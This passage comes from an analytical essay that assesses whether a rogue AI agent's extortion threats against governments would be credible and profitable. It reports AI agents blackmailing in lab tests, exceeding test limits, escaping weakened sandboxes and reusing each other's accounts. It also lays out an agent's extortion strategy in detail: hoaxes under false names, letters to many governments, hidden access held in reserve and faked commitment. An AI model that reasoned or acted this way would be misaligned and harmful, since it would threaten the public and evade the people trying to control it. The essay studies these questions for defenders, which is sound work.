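Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. Some of the prompts contained errors that led agents to believe they could not finish the exercise without going beyond its limits. This resembles the forced choice in Anthropic's tests, except that AISI created it by accident. These errors cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond the limits in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

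Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the 10 runs with unauthorized actions, or about one in five of the 43 runs it took part in. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other one, out of 35 runs. These rates are rough, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

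According to the technical report quoted by Willison, it is also uncertain whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. This made no difference to the maintainer, because the malicious code was real either way. An agent that believed it was role-playing in an exercise could send a government an equally serious threat.

### From small threats to mass harm

Of these cases, only the laboratory tests clearly involved a conditional threat that nobody had asked the model to make. Criminals were behind the real extortion, and the agents that probably acted on their own did not offer to stop in exchange for anything. The evidence that an agent might threaten a government on its own initiative therefore comes mostly from scenarios that researchers invented.

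The small cases are also weak evidence of whether an agent could cause mass harm. Alex found the damaging secret in its inbox, MJ Rathbun needed only a blog, and JadePuffer's agent had an administrator's password for a poorly protected database. An outbreak or a long power failure would be far harder to cause. But agents already have the skills to bluff, since they can research a target, write to it persuasively and invent people to support their claims.

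The blackmail rates from the laboratory can't be used to estimate how often agents would threaten mass deaths. That depends on how often agents end up in a situation where a threat looks like their best option, and on how many of them would then threaten mass deaths. Both numbers could be tiny and still matter. For example, if one in a million agent runs reached such a situation, and 1% of those agents threatened mass deaths, a billion runs would produce 10 threats.

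An agent may also choose small threats because they provoke a smaller response. MJ Rathbun was still operating days after its attack on Shambaugh, whereas police in several countries would probably look for an agent that threatened mass deaths. Many small threats can still add up to a disaster. Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people. An agent that locked the records of 500 clinics and demanded a modest sum from each could disrupt a country's health care without contacting its government. Each clinic would decide separately whether to pay, and the emergency office might not realize for some time that one agent was behind all the attacks.

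## Whether an agent's threat would be believed

The emergency office should find an AI agent's threat of a power failure easier to believe than its threat of an outbreak. Agents have already broken into companies' computers, whereas making a biological weapon takes a laboratory and people to work in it. Besides the agent's ability, the office must judge whether it would carry out the threat if refused and hold back if paid. The agent would probably find it hardest to prove that it would hold back.

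### Outbreaks

There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous organism, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. An agent can read papers and write plans, but someone else would have to do most of the physical work. Whether an agent's biological threat is real therefore depends partly on how well AI models can guide people in a laboratory.

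Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on tasks that together modeled the making of a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

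With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was wide, from 0.74 times (less likely) to 2.62 times. People with AI models also tended to get further before they failed. Mid-2025 models probably helped a little, but most novices failed with or without them.

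Whether newer models would help more depends on why the trial's participants failed. They may have lacked practical laboratory skills, which are hard to learn from written instructions. But the research groups SecureBio and RAND studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, so the trial is a weak guide to what they can do.

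Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached only CB-1. It made the same judgment about Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026), published three weeks later.

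Anthropic did not think that Mythos 5.2, released in November, had reached CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams used the model to produce reports. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's verdict but complains that it is unclear what score would have changed it.

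OpenAI treats all three of its GPT-5.6 models as "High" in biological and chemical risk. In its earlier report on GPT-5, OpenAI defined this level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and said it was applying the label as a precaution, without definitive evidence. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested how much of a simulated laboratory project its newer GPT-6.2 Astra could run on its own. The company has not yet decided what result would be worrying. Two experts in pandemic science found that the model struggled to come up with new biological threats.

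A "High" rating concerns help for a person who wants to do harm, so the emergency office should not read it as a finding that an agent could cause an outbreak. A rogue agent would first need to find such a person or deceive someone. Perhaps few people have the necessary skills and access. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports two experts' estimates of how many people in the United States could misuse viral genomes. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, and the other estimated 40 to 70 in total.

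The best reason not to dismiss these threats is how quickly models are improving. The estimated time that Anthropic's models save experts nearly doubled in seven weeks, although the experts still didn't produce a feasible plan. An office that relies on a year-old assessment may be judging a much weaker model than the one that made the threat.

### Power failures

An agent does not need a laboratory to attack a power company through its computers. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software flaws in one of Anthropic's tests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Because the flaws were already public, the test is weaker evidence of a model's ability to find new ones. But an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six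 of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found were missed by every other leading model the firm tried.

Agents have also attacked real systems, at Hugging Face and during AISI's tests. Attackers often do not need new flaws, as JadePuffer showed. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, but this is only mildly reassuring for a power company whose outdated software has known flaws.

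Keeping a country without power is still much harder than breaking into a company's computers. An attacker would have to reach the equipment that controls the supply, understand it and defeat the engineers trying to restore service. None of the AI incidents described so far comes close to this. A smaller attack can still cause wide disruption, as the one on Colonial Pipeline did. The office should therefore find a threat of a short local outage fairly believable, but ask for much more evidence before believing a threat of a long national one.

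Defenders can use the same models. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find in Firefox. The balance between attack and defense will therefore vary between companies, so the office would need to know how well the threatened company maintains its systems.

The office should also ask which model the agent runs on. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 to organizations it has approved, and the public version has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. A rogue agent would need a stolen copy of the weights to run such a model outside the company's control. It could more easily use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and whose safety training users can remove. Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by months rather than years. A rogue agent may therefore gain abilities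 fairly soon that only closed models have today, although the largest open-weight models need powerful computers to run.

### The dilemma of proof

An agent able to carry out its threat could try to prove it, but evidence that convinces the office may also help people stop the agent. The Wilmington thief's proof, for example, pointed investigators to people with access to the plant.

If an agent proves that it can get into a computer system, the system's owners can look for the way in, close it and warn others who use the same software, so the agent may lose the ability it has just proved. Evidence of a biological capability would have to come from a physical place, which would give investigators people and suppliers to look for, but they might not find the source quickly. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American expert group, believes the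 methods for tracing biological attacks have improved since 2001 but are still not fully ready.

A demonstration can also be too small to prove that the agent could carry out its full threat. An agent that cuts the power to one district may have found the only badly protected network in the country.

A letter without proof is harder to interpret. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI system defending a castle that may be strong or weak. An attacker would leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the surrounding fields if it could not tell which it faced. If everyone knows that the system cannot lie, it will say so when the castle is strong, so its silence would reveal that the castle is weak. Similarly, if an agent could prove a real threat without effort or risk, a lack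 of proof would reveal a bluff.

Because proof is hard to provide, its absence is weaker evidence that the sender lacks the means to carry out the threat. In the earlier example, one letter in 100 came from a sender with the means to do $10 billion of harm, and paying was worth $5 million to the office. Suppose half of the senders with the means would offer proof and no hoaxer could. A letter without proof then has about a 0.5% chance of being from a sender with the means, and paying is worth $2.5 million, which is more than the $2 million demand. If 90% of those senders would offer proof, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and paying is worth about $500,000.

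An agent that mainly wants money has a strong reason to show what it can do, but one that mainly wants to avoid a takedown may prefer to reveal as little as possible. The office should therefore treat a lack of proof as weaker evidence of a bluff when the agent demands an end to the takedown.

The office can ask for proof without promising anything in return, as the police did in Orlando. The reply may help investigators even if it proves nothing, and waiting for it gives them time. But a demand for proof could encourage the agent to cause harm as a demonstration, so the office should ask only for evidence the agent can provide without harming anyone.

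### Hoaxes written by machines

Assessors of nuclear threats judged letters partly by their technical accuracy and style. Accuracy was useful evidence because few hoaxers knew enough to write a convincing letter, but language models now let almost anyone imitate an expert.

Suppose that 1% of threat letters come from senders who could carry out their threats, and that a technical reviewer finds 90% of those letters convincing but only 5% of the hoaxes. A letter that passes the review then has about a 15% chance of being real. If hoaxers use language models and 90% of their letters pass too, that chance stays at 1%.

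An expert may still notice mistakes that an amateur would miss. According to passages thezvi quotes, Mythos 5.2 cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Such mistakes could suggest that a model wrote the letter, but a human hoaxer might have used the same model. If the sender really is an agent, the mistakes are also a reason to doubt its ability, because an agent that misjudges the science in its letter would probably misjudge it when planning an attack.

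The clues that Murray Miron looked for in writing style have become less informative too. A language model can write like a frightened student or a calm professional, whoever is using it. Unrelated hoaxers who use the same model may send letters so similar that analysts wrongly attribute them to one sender. A single agent could also vary its style enough to look like many senders.

Assessors will have to rely more on facts they can check. A language model can invent a serial number but is very unlikely to guess the number of a container that is actually missing. Assessors can also learn from behavior. Sysdig recognized JadePuffer's agent partly by how quickly it corrected a failed login, which a ransom note would not have shown.

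Even simple checks would take a lot of staff time if the office received a very large number of letters, so it would need an automatic filter. Suppose it receives 10,000 letters, one of them real, and the filter rejects 99% of hoaxes but only 1% of real threats. About 100 hoaxes would remain, few enough for specialists to read, but there would be a 1% chance that the filter had discarded the real letter. Hoaxers could also fill their letters with claims that take days to check, so the filter should start with claims that staff can check in minutes.

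### Would it act after a refusal?

The office may conclude that the agent has the means to do the harm. But the agent would gain little by doing it after a refusal, and the hunt for it would intensify. This is a good reason to doubt the threat if the agent understands its own interests. However, the July agents attacked Hugging Face for information that did not help them pass their test, and JadePuffer's agent threw away the only key it could have sold. An agent might carry out a pointless threat through a similar mistake.

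Developers have made some kinds of unauthorized behavior less common. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened enclosure. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the enclosure in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict. The figures are only loosely relevant to extortion, because breaking a rule to finish a task is very different from killing people after a demand is refused.

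An agent's tendency to make mistakes gives it little bargaining power, because it could make the same mistakes after being paid. To profit from the threat, the agent has to convince the office that refusing to pay would make the harm more likely. It could try committing itself in advance.

### Can software bind itself?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that technology for making AI agents' promises trustworthy could also make their threats credible. For example, ransomware would be more effective if the attacker could bind itself to restore the victim's data after payment. Software seems well suited to such commitments because a program can follow a fixed rule without the second thoughts a person might have. An agent might bind itself by opening its code to inspection, handing the decision to an automatic mechanism, or changing its own goals.

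In principle, one party can inspect another's program to see what it will do, but Hammond and colleagues note that this kind of transparency between agents has no practical applications yet. One reason is that an AI agent's decisions depend largely on its model's weights, billions of numbers that nobody can read like a list of instructions.

The office could instead run a copy of the agent many times and see how it responds to refusals. The agent would first have to give the office a copy of itself, which would greatly help the takedown. The copy might also behave differently if it suspected a test, and the office could not be sure that the copies still at large had the same weights and instructions.

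With an automatic mechanism, the agent would no longer decide whether to carry out the threat. Hammond and colleagues describe a Cold War example, the Soviet Perimeter or "Dead Hand" system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. American officials at least knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles. The emergency office would have to take the agent's word for both the weapon and the mechanism. It should also suspect that the agent had kept a secret way to stop the mechanism, since that would reduce the agent's risk without making the threat less frightening.

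Even a genuine mechanism could make the agent's promise less reliable, because it might treat a delayed payment or a network fault as a refusal. Human supervision does not always prevent such errors. In 2003, an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board, although its operators had a minute to override it. If the agent cannot stop the mechanism, it cannot guarantee that paying will prevent the harm.

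The third method is to change what the agent wants. In a game that Miller and colleagues describe, an AI system threatens to punish a person called Alice unless she treats it well. She has no reason to believe the threat if punishing her would only waste the system's resources. But if the system first changes its goals so that it strongly dislikes breaking its word, it will want to punish her if she refuses, which gives her a reason to comply. The change can serve even the system's original goals, because the system gets what it wanted without having to punish her.

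This works only if Alice can see that the system's goals have changed. Miller and colleagues point out that the system would do even better if it only pretended to change, so others should demand evidence that is hard to fake. It could also make a real change but hide a program that later restores its old goals. A target that suspects this has less reason to believe the system's threats or promises.

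Some current agents, like MJ Rathbun, can edit their instructions, although current agents do not have a single written goal that they can edit. Before making a threat, an agent that can edit its instructions can add an order never to back down, but it can also delete that order if the target refuses. Retraining the model would be harder to undo, but outsiders would find it even harder to confirm than an edit to the instructions.

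Software might therefore be able to commit itself more firmly than a person can, but a rogue agent would struggle to prove that it had done so. People can ask a third party to enforce their commitments, but the agent would have trouble finding one that the office trusted.

Still, if the possible harm is large enough, the office may have reason to pay without proof that the agent is committed. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent has bound itself to cause $10 billion of harm if refused and none if paid. If the agent certainly has the means, paying is worth $100 million. If there is only a 1% chance that it has the means, paying is worth $1 million, which is less than the $2 million demand. So doubt about the agent's means can give the office reason to refuse even when it cannot rule out a commitment.

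Commitment is also dangerous for the agent, because the other side may have committed itself too. Miller and colleagues describe two agents that get nothing unless they agree on how to divide $100. If each has changed its goals so that it will not accept less than $80, both get nothing. If an agent had committed to carrying out its threat and a government had committed to refusing its demands, the result could be a disaster that neither wanted.

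### Can one copy promise for the others?

A rogue agent would find it especially hard to assure its target that paying will prevent the harm, because it would usually still be able to do harm after being paid. If the threat is biological, the agent might not even control the harm. Practitioners told Olvera that biological weapons are poor weapons partly because nobody can control when or where a virus spreads.

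The agent may also have many copies. Hammond and colleagues discuss the idea that similar agents will tend to make similar choices, so each can treat its own decision as evidence of what the others will do. If that is right, one copy's promise is some evidence of how the rest will act. But copies that start out identical can receive different instructions and learn different things. The July agents came from a few models but still interfered with one another.

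Suppose an agent has 1,000 copies, each of which could do the harm. If they all follow one decision, and there is a 99.9% chance that this decision is to keep the promise, the office can be 99.9% sure that every copy will keep it. But if each copy decides independently with the same reliability, the chance that all of them keep the promise is only 37%. To raise that chance to 95%, each copy would have to break the promise less than once in about 20,000 cases.

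The office would not know how many copies there were or how closely their decisions matched. Only the copies that could do the harm matter, and there may be far fewer of those. But even a copy that keeps its promise can leave something dangerous behind. In AISI's tests, later agents found and used the accounts that an earlier agent had left.

One copy could make a more reliable promise if it controlled the others, for instance by holding passwords they all needed. But then investigators could stop the whole group by finding that copy. A group without a controlling copy would be harder to shut down, but no copy could reliably make promises for the others.

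### Imitators and reputation

Once news of a threat got out, other people and agents could write to the office under the same name. The original sender could guard against this by signing its messages with a secret digital key, so the office could check that a new message came from someone with the same key. But all the agent's copies might have the key, including any that no longer followed the others. A hoaxer can also sign messages, so a signature is no evidence that the sender can carry out the threat.

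Hammond and colleagues suggest giving AI agents unique identifiers so that they can build reputations, which could help people decide which agents to trust in ordinary business. But a rogue agent would have good reason to avoid any system that made it easier to trace, and a government could not safely rely on an identifier that the agent had issued to itself.

Without a trusted identity, a rogue agent would struggle to build a reputation like that of a ransomware gang, and it would also have to survive long enough to use one. Hammond and colleagues point out that gaining a reputation for carrying out threats requires bearing the losses from doing so and escaping punishment afterward. A gang can lock one company's files and move on to the next. An agent that had caused mass deaths would be much more believable the next time, but far more people would be trying to shut it down.

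A reputation for holding back after payment would be even harder to establish. If a government pays and no outbreak follows, the agent may have kept its word, or it may never have had the means to cause one. Even after ten such payments, it might have been bluffing every time. Governments that had paid would also have reason to keep quiet, so later targets might never learn of the payments. An agent's record would be more informative if it threatened power supplies, because a target can see whether its power returns after it pays.

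Even a good record might not reassure the office. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI system's reputation would be less trustworthy if the system could change its own goals. After breaking a promise, it could change its goals again to win back trust, so it would lose less by cheating than a person would. A rogue agent could also abandon its old name and write to the next government under a new one.

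## What an agent could gain by threatening

Even if a government believed an agent's threat, the agent might gain little from making it. The agent can probably make more money from small crimes that attract less attention, and no government can promise it lasting protection from being shut down. A threat is more likely to get it something smaller, such as a few days' delay while officials decide what to do.

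### One large demand or many small ones

Premise 1, that the agent wants something others can give, is easy to accept if the thing is money, because an agent that rents computers has bills to pay. Premise 6 is harder to accept, because the agent has ways to pay those bills other than making threats.

In an invented example, an agent demands $50 million from one government, which has a 2% chance of paying, so the threat earns $1 million on average. The agent could instead lock the files of 200 businesses and demand $200,000 from each. If a quarter of them pay, close to the rate that ransomware negotiators saw in late 2025, the agent makes $10 million. The threat against the government would have to succeed 20% of the time to earn as much on average.

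Even 2% is probably too high an estimate of the chance of payment. No nuclear extortionist in the public record kept any money. If all 350 or so of them had asked for money and none got it, the same calculation as for hoaxes would put the chance of payment below about 0.9%, though some wanted other things and a few payments may have stayed secret. In the earlier example, paying removed only $5 million of expected harm, so that office would have refused a demand for $50 million, and the 2% is the chance of reaching a much more frightened office.

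The ransoms are also a steadier income, which matters to an agent that loses its computers if it misses a bill. The letter has a 98% chance of earning nothing. If the 200 businesses decide independently, between 38 and 62 of them will usually pay, for a total of $7.6 million to $12.4 million.

The comparison slightly overstates the income from ransoms because it assumes that all 200 break-ins succeed. If half of them failed, the agent would still make $5 million, five times as much as from the letter. It could also steal computing power directly, without making any demands, by running on badly protected servers whose owners don't notice.

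### The cost of a bigger hunt

A threat of mass deaths would bring in organizations that don't normally look for computer criminals, such as intelligence agencies and the governments of other threatened countries. Suppose the agent earns $1 million a month from quiet crime, and investigators have a 5% chance each month of shutting it down for good. It can expect to last about 20 months and earn $20 million. If the threat raises the monthly risk to 20%, those figures fall to five months and $5 million. The agent would lose $15 million in expected income, and the government would need to be at least 30% likely to pay the $50 million demanded to make up for that loss.

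An agent that is likely to be shut down soon has less to lose. If investigators have a 50% chance each month of shutting it down, it can expect to earn only $2 million more. A letter that raises the risk to 60% lowers its expected earnings to about $1.7 million. The letter earns $1 million on average, which exceeds the loss of roughly $300,000, so the agent gains by sending it.

A successful takedown may therefore make a threat more likely. The emergency office could take the letter as a sign that the police are succeeding, but a hoaxer who had read about the takedown might also write then.

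### Collecting and spending $50 million

An AI agent could collect in cryptocurrency and avoid the handovers where so many food extortionists were caught. But investigators would track a payment of $50 million as soon as it left the treasury. The US government recovered 85% of the bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline paid. If it froze the same share of this payment, the agent would keep $7.5 million, and the average income from the letter would fall to $150,000. Investigators can trace small ransoms too, but the agent can spread those over many addresses and lose some without losing them all.

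Then the agent has to spend the money. If it needs $20,000 a month to keep running, $50 million would last more than 200 years, so most of the money is useless to it unless it wants to grow. Growing quickly means renting a lot of computing power at once, and governments could ask cloud companies to look for new customers who do that. The agent could pay people to rent the computers for it, but they might keep the money or go to the police.

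The agent might avoid some of the problems with demanding money by demanding computing power instead. Accepting it from a government would be risky, though, because the government would know where the computers were and could turn them off.

One advantage of demanding money is that a government can hand it over quickly. In the doctoral thesis *Nuclear Terrorism and Rational Choice*, Ellingsen (2009) uses game theory to study what a terrorist group could do with a nuclear bomb, and argues that demands are more likely to succeed if the government can meet them quickly. For example, a government can release prisoners almost at once, but withdrawing an army takes time. Meanwhile, the government can hunt for the bomb, and the group has to keep up its threat until the withdrawal is complete.

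Ellingsen also thinks the group would have to give up the bomb in return, since otherwise it could keep making new demands. A rogue agent whose threat depends on something it knows has nothing similar to give up.

### Why an agent might send the letter anyway

Sending a hoax costs almost nothing, and the agent doesn't have to choose between letters and ransoms. It can do both. The main cost of a letter is the bigger hunt, which the agent might avoid by signing the letter as a terrorist group. The police would then look for the wrong people, and the money would be worth just as much. (The trick is no use to an agent that wants protection, because nobody can agree to leave it alone without knowing that it exists.)

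The agent can also write to fifty governments instead of one. If each had a 2% chance of paying, the agent would earn $50 million on average, much more than from the ransoms. But the governments would compare their letters, and the similarities would make them look like a mass mailing. If that cut each government's chance of paying to 0.1%, the agent would earn an average of $2.5 million.

| Plan (invented numbers) | Demand | Chance that each target pays | Average income |
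|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to one government | $50 million | 2% | $1 million |
| Letters to fifty governments | $50 million each | 0.1% | $2.5 million |
| Ransoms from 200 businesses | $200,000 each | 25% | $10 million |

The letters would bring in more on average than the ransoms if each government has more than a 0.4% chance of paying. Nobody, including an agent, knows the real figure well enough to say whether it is higher than that. So premise 6 probably fails for an agent that has a good income and would have to reveal itself, but it can easily hold for one that is bluffing under a false name. The emergency office should expect most demands for money to come from senders who have little to lose and no means of carrying out their threats.

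### Protection from a takedown

When an agent demands protection, the difficulty is premise 5, that what the agent demands can be delivered and kept. The police would have to stop the takedown and not resume it for as long as the agent wants to exist. Unlike a ransom, which a government can finish paying, this demand is never fully met, so the threat has to keep working as a deterrent.

Because the agent runs on computers in several countries, the threat would also have to deter every state whose police might act, every cloud company that might close an account, and every investigator who might publish the agent's location. Hobbyists found the fleet of agents that was investigating Chengdu Zoo, and a government could hardly have promised that those hobbyists would hold back.

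Suppose that only 100 parties matter and that each has a 1% chance of acting against the agent in any month. The chance that all of them leave it alone is 37% for one month and about six in a million for a year. For the agent to have a 90% chance of being left alone for a year, each party's chance of acting in any month would have to be below about 0.01%.

This is too strict in one way, because an agent only needs enough places to run and can survive losing an account or two. But each time a company closes an account, the agent has to either carry out its threat or do nothing. Killing thousands of people because a company in another country closed an account would be absurd, and would turn everyone against the agent. If it does nothing, the other 99 learn that they can close accounts too. A threat of short power cuts would suit small violations better than a threat of an outbreak.

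The need for secrecy is another problem. Ellingsen argues that a group that really wants concessions should threaten the government privately, since public panic makes it harder for officials to trust the group and give in. A government could pay money in secret, but it couldn't secretly arrange for cloud companies around the world to keep one customer's accounts open, because the companies would need to know which customer. A list of accounts that nobody may close would also be very useful to anyone trying to find the agent.

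Ellingsen considers the closest human equivalent, a terrorist group that hides a nuclear bomb in a city to deter attacks on itself. The bomb might have to deter the government for decades, but he expects deterrence to fail much sooner, because no government would accept living with the bomb and over time it would come to prefer the risk of trying to remove it. Governments would probably respond the same way to a rogue agent that had shown it could cause mass deaths. The threat would give them a much stronger reason to get rid of an agent they might otherwise have treated as one more computer criminal.

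The agent's ability to carry out its threat might not last for decades. Companies replace old software and repair known flaws, so an agent that can cut off the power this year may no longer have access next year. It would have to keep finding new ways to do harm to stay protected.

### What nuclear weapons have won for states

States have much more experience than criminals of threatening mass deaths, and they can usually prove that they have the means. If nuclear weapons made other countries give in to demands, that would be a reason to expect more from an agent's threat. *Standoffs*, a chapter of a book by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, summarizes the traditional view that few things short of national survival are worth suffering a nuclear attack for. On this view, a country with nuclear weapons should get its way more often, even if it never mentions them.

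Sechser and Fuhrmann think this is wrong. For an earlier article, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), they collected more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded something of another and threatened military force. They found that demands from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states, even after trying to account for how states choose which threats to make. They accept that nuclear weapons may still help with deterrence.

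The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of the book, reports on data covering 210 threats. Nuclear states succeeded with only 10, or 20% of the threats they made, compared with 32% for states without nuclear weapons. Their success rate was even lower, at 16%, when the target had no nuclear weapons. One of the failures was an American demand on North Vietnam in 1964.

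Ten successes at a rate of 20% imply only about 50 nuclear attempts, so the gap between 20% and 32% could be due to chance. The data are stronger evidence that nuclear weapons gave no great advantage than that they lowered the success rate.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that nuclear weapons are not useful for conquest, because a state that wants a province gains little by destroying it. Using them as punishment would also bring severe consequences for the state itself. By the same reasoning, an outbreak looks like a poor tool for an agent that wants money. Breaking into computers works better for both taking and punishing, since the agent can take money or computing power directly and loses very little by locking a company's files.

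Several critics doubt that success rates can measure the power of a threat. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva describes a hypothetical strong state that demands 90% of what is in dispute and a weak one that demands 30%. If each succeeds half the time, their success rates are identical, but the strong state gets more. Nuclear states may succeed no more often than others because they demand more.

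Another study, published in the same journal issue as the 2013 article, seemed to contradict Sechser and Fuhrmann's results. It used an older, widely accepted dataset of crises. Its author responded to the apparent conflict in another Duck of Minerva post. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right.

Reviewers of the book raised further problems in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*. Ambitious states and those with dangerous neighbors are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could distort any comparison with states that lack them. One reviewer, Beardsley, also asked how much the results depend on who counts as the challenger in a crisis, using the Cuban Missile Crisis as his example. All the reviewers still recommended the book.

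*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) makes the criticism most relevant to a rogue agent. It separates crises that both sides could see coming from threats that take the target by surprise. In a foreseeable crisis, a state that expected to lose would have backed out early, so the two sides that remain are fairly evenly matched and the outcome is hard to predict. A surprised target had no chance to back out, so a large advantage in the ability to do nuclear damage should help the threatener. The paper counts 30% of nuclear compellence cases as successes.

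Because a threat from a rogue agent would be a surprise, this argument suggests that an agent that could cause mass deaths, and had proved it, might do better than the average nuclear state. Downes and Glaser make a later version of the argument in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, and complain that both sides of the debate have neglected this kind of selection.

The emergency office can't use these percentages to estimate how likely an agent is to succeed. In the money example, the letter would have to work 20% of the time to match the ransoms, which happens to be how often the nuclear states succeeded. The agent might succeed less often because, unlike those states, it has no weapon that everyone knows about. But it might succeed more often because states tend to demand things that matter more to a government than $50 million.

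The possible exception for deterrence may not extend to an agent that wants protection from a takedown. The agent's threat may be as believable as that of a state defending its own territory, but a takedown is usually less obvious than an invasion because it consists of hundreds of small actions by people who may not know about one another. Some of them may not even know that the customer they are cutting off is an AI agent.

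### Holding a weapon in reserve

In *Between acquisition and use*, McIntosh and Storey (2018) challenged many officials' assumption that a terrorist group with a nuclear bomb would set it off as soon as it could. They explained their reasoning for a wider audience in a 2019 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which a US Air Force research center reprinted in its newsletter (USAF CSDS, 2019).

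They describe four things a group could do with a bomb besides detonating it. It could announce the bomb and set conditions, which is blackmail. It could announce the bomb without saying under what conditions it would use it ("opacity"). It could keep the bomb secret while talking about what it would do if it had one ("latency"). Or it could say nothing until the right moment ("dormancy"). A group can move from silence toward open threats, but it can hardly go back, because others will remember the bomb.

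On this view, a group that detonates its bomb loses its bargaining chip and gets nothing in return. Supporters may be horrified, donors may leave, factions may split off, and the attacked state and its allies would respond with enormous force. McIntosh and Storey add that even a group that won all its demands could still expect airstrikes or financial sanctions afterward. This suggests that an agent could have trouble trading its threat for safety.

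*Defending the "Acquisition-use presumption" in assessing the likelihood of nuclear terrorism* (2019), a reply published a year later in the same journal, rejects the three main claims of this argument: that a group has better options than an attack, that its internal politics would hold it back, and that an attack would put it in greater danger. It concludes that analysts should keep presuming that a group with a nuclear bomb would use it. No terrorist group has ever had one, so neither side can cite an actual case.

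Ellingsen agrees with the reply that an attack is more likely than blackmail, but for a different reason. In the simplest version of his game, the government can use force, concede or dismiss the threat. He assumes that force always works and has no downside for the government, and that the group would gain something from an explosion even if nobody conceded. Force is then the government's best response to a real threat. A group that foresees this would rather attack without warning than threaten first and lose the bomb. When he relaxes some of these assumptions, he still finds that blackmail and deterrence are almost never the best use of a bomb.

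The result assumes that the group likes killing people. An agent that wants money or wants to keep running would gain nothing from an outbreak, so it would have no reason to prefer an attack to a threat. Ellingsen leaves out groups that would gain nothing from an attack because he doubts anyone would believe their threats. Force is also less certain to work against an agent with an unknown number of copies than against people guarding one heavy object.

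Some of McIntosh and Storey's reasons for restraint don't apply to an agent either. It has no villages to feed and may have no donors or recruits to lose. But keeping quiet is still valuable to an agent. One that had broken into a power company's computers could keep its access secret while it supported itself through small crimes, and use it for a threat only when a takedown was about to succeed. If agents did behave this way, a long period without threats would not show that they were unable to make one.

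### A scenario with a settlement

The best-known description of a rogue agent that bargains its way to safety is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), written as an alternative to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. In it, agents start copying themselves across cloud computers in mid-2026, and about 100,000 are running by November. No one has publicly confirmed that this has happened.

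In Ånestrand's scenario, 70% of the agents earn money, legally or illegally, 20% fight for governments online, and only 3% set out to do harm. Governments can't remove all the agents without closing most data centers, so they go after the most harmful first. An agent is therefore more likely to survive by quietly making money, as with the invented numbers above.

In 2027 a terrorist organization uses a few copies of a stolen model to start work on a biological weapon, hoping to hold millions of people to ransom. People make the plan, and the agents help with it. An engineered pandemic breaks out that August, possibly from this project or from careless research. The summary mentions no ransom payment.

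The settlement comes later and involves a far more powerful system. An AI called Agent-4 learns that its developer is about to replace it, escapes, and builds a successor, Agent-5. The United States and China respond by building a superintelligence together. Agent-5 has fewer resources, but each side could destroy the other, so they negotiate, and Agent-5 receives territory in space.

Ånestrand wrote this scenario to start a discussion, and it is not evidence that a real agent could get such a deal. But it shows what he had to include to make one plausible. Agent-5 can threaten its opponents with destruction, and they know it. It faces two superpowers acting together, which can promise far more than one emergency office could. It also goes to live somewhere with no cloud companies. The agent in the invented case has none of these advantages.

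### Smaller gains

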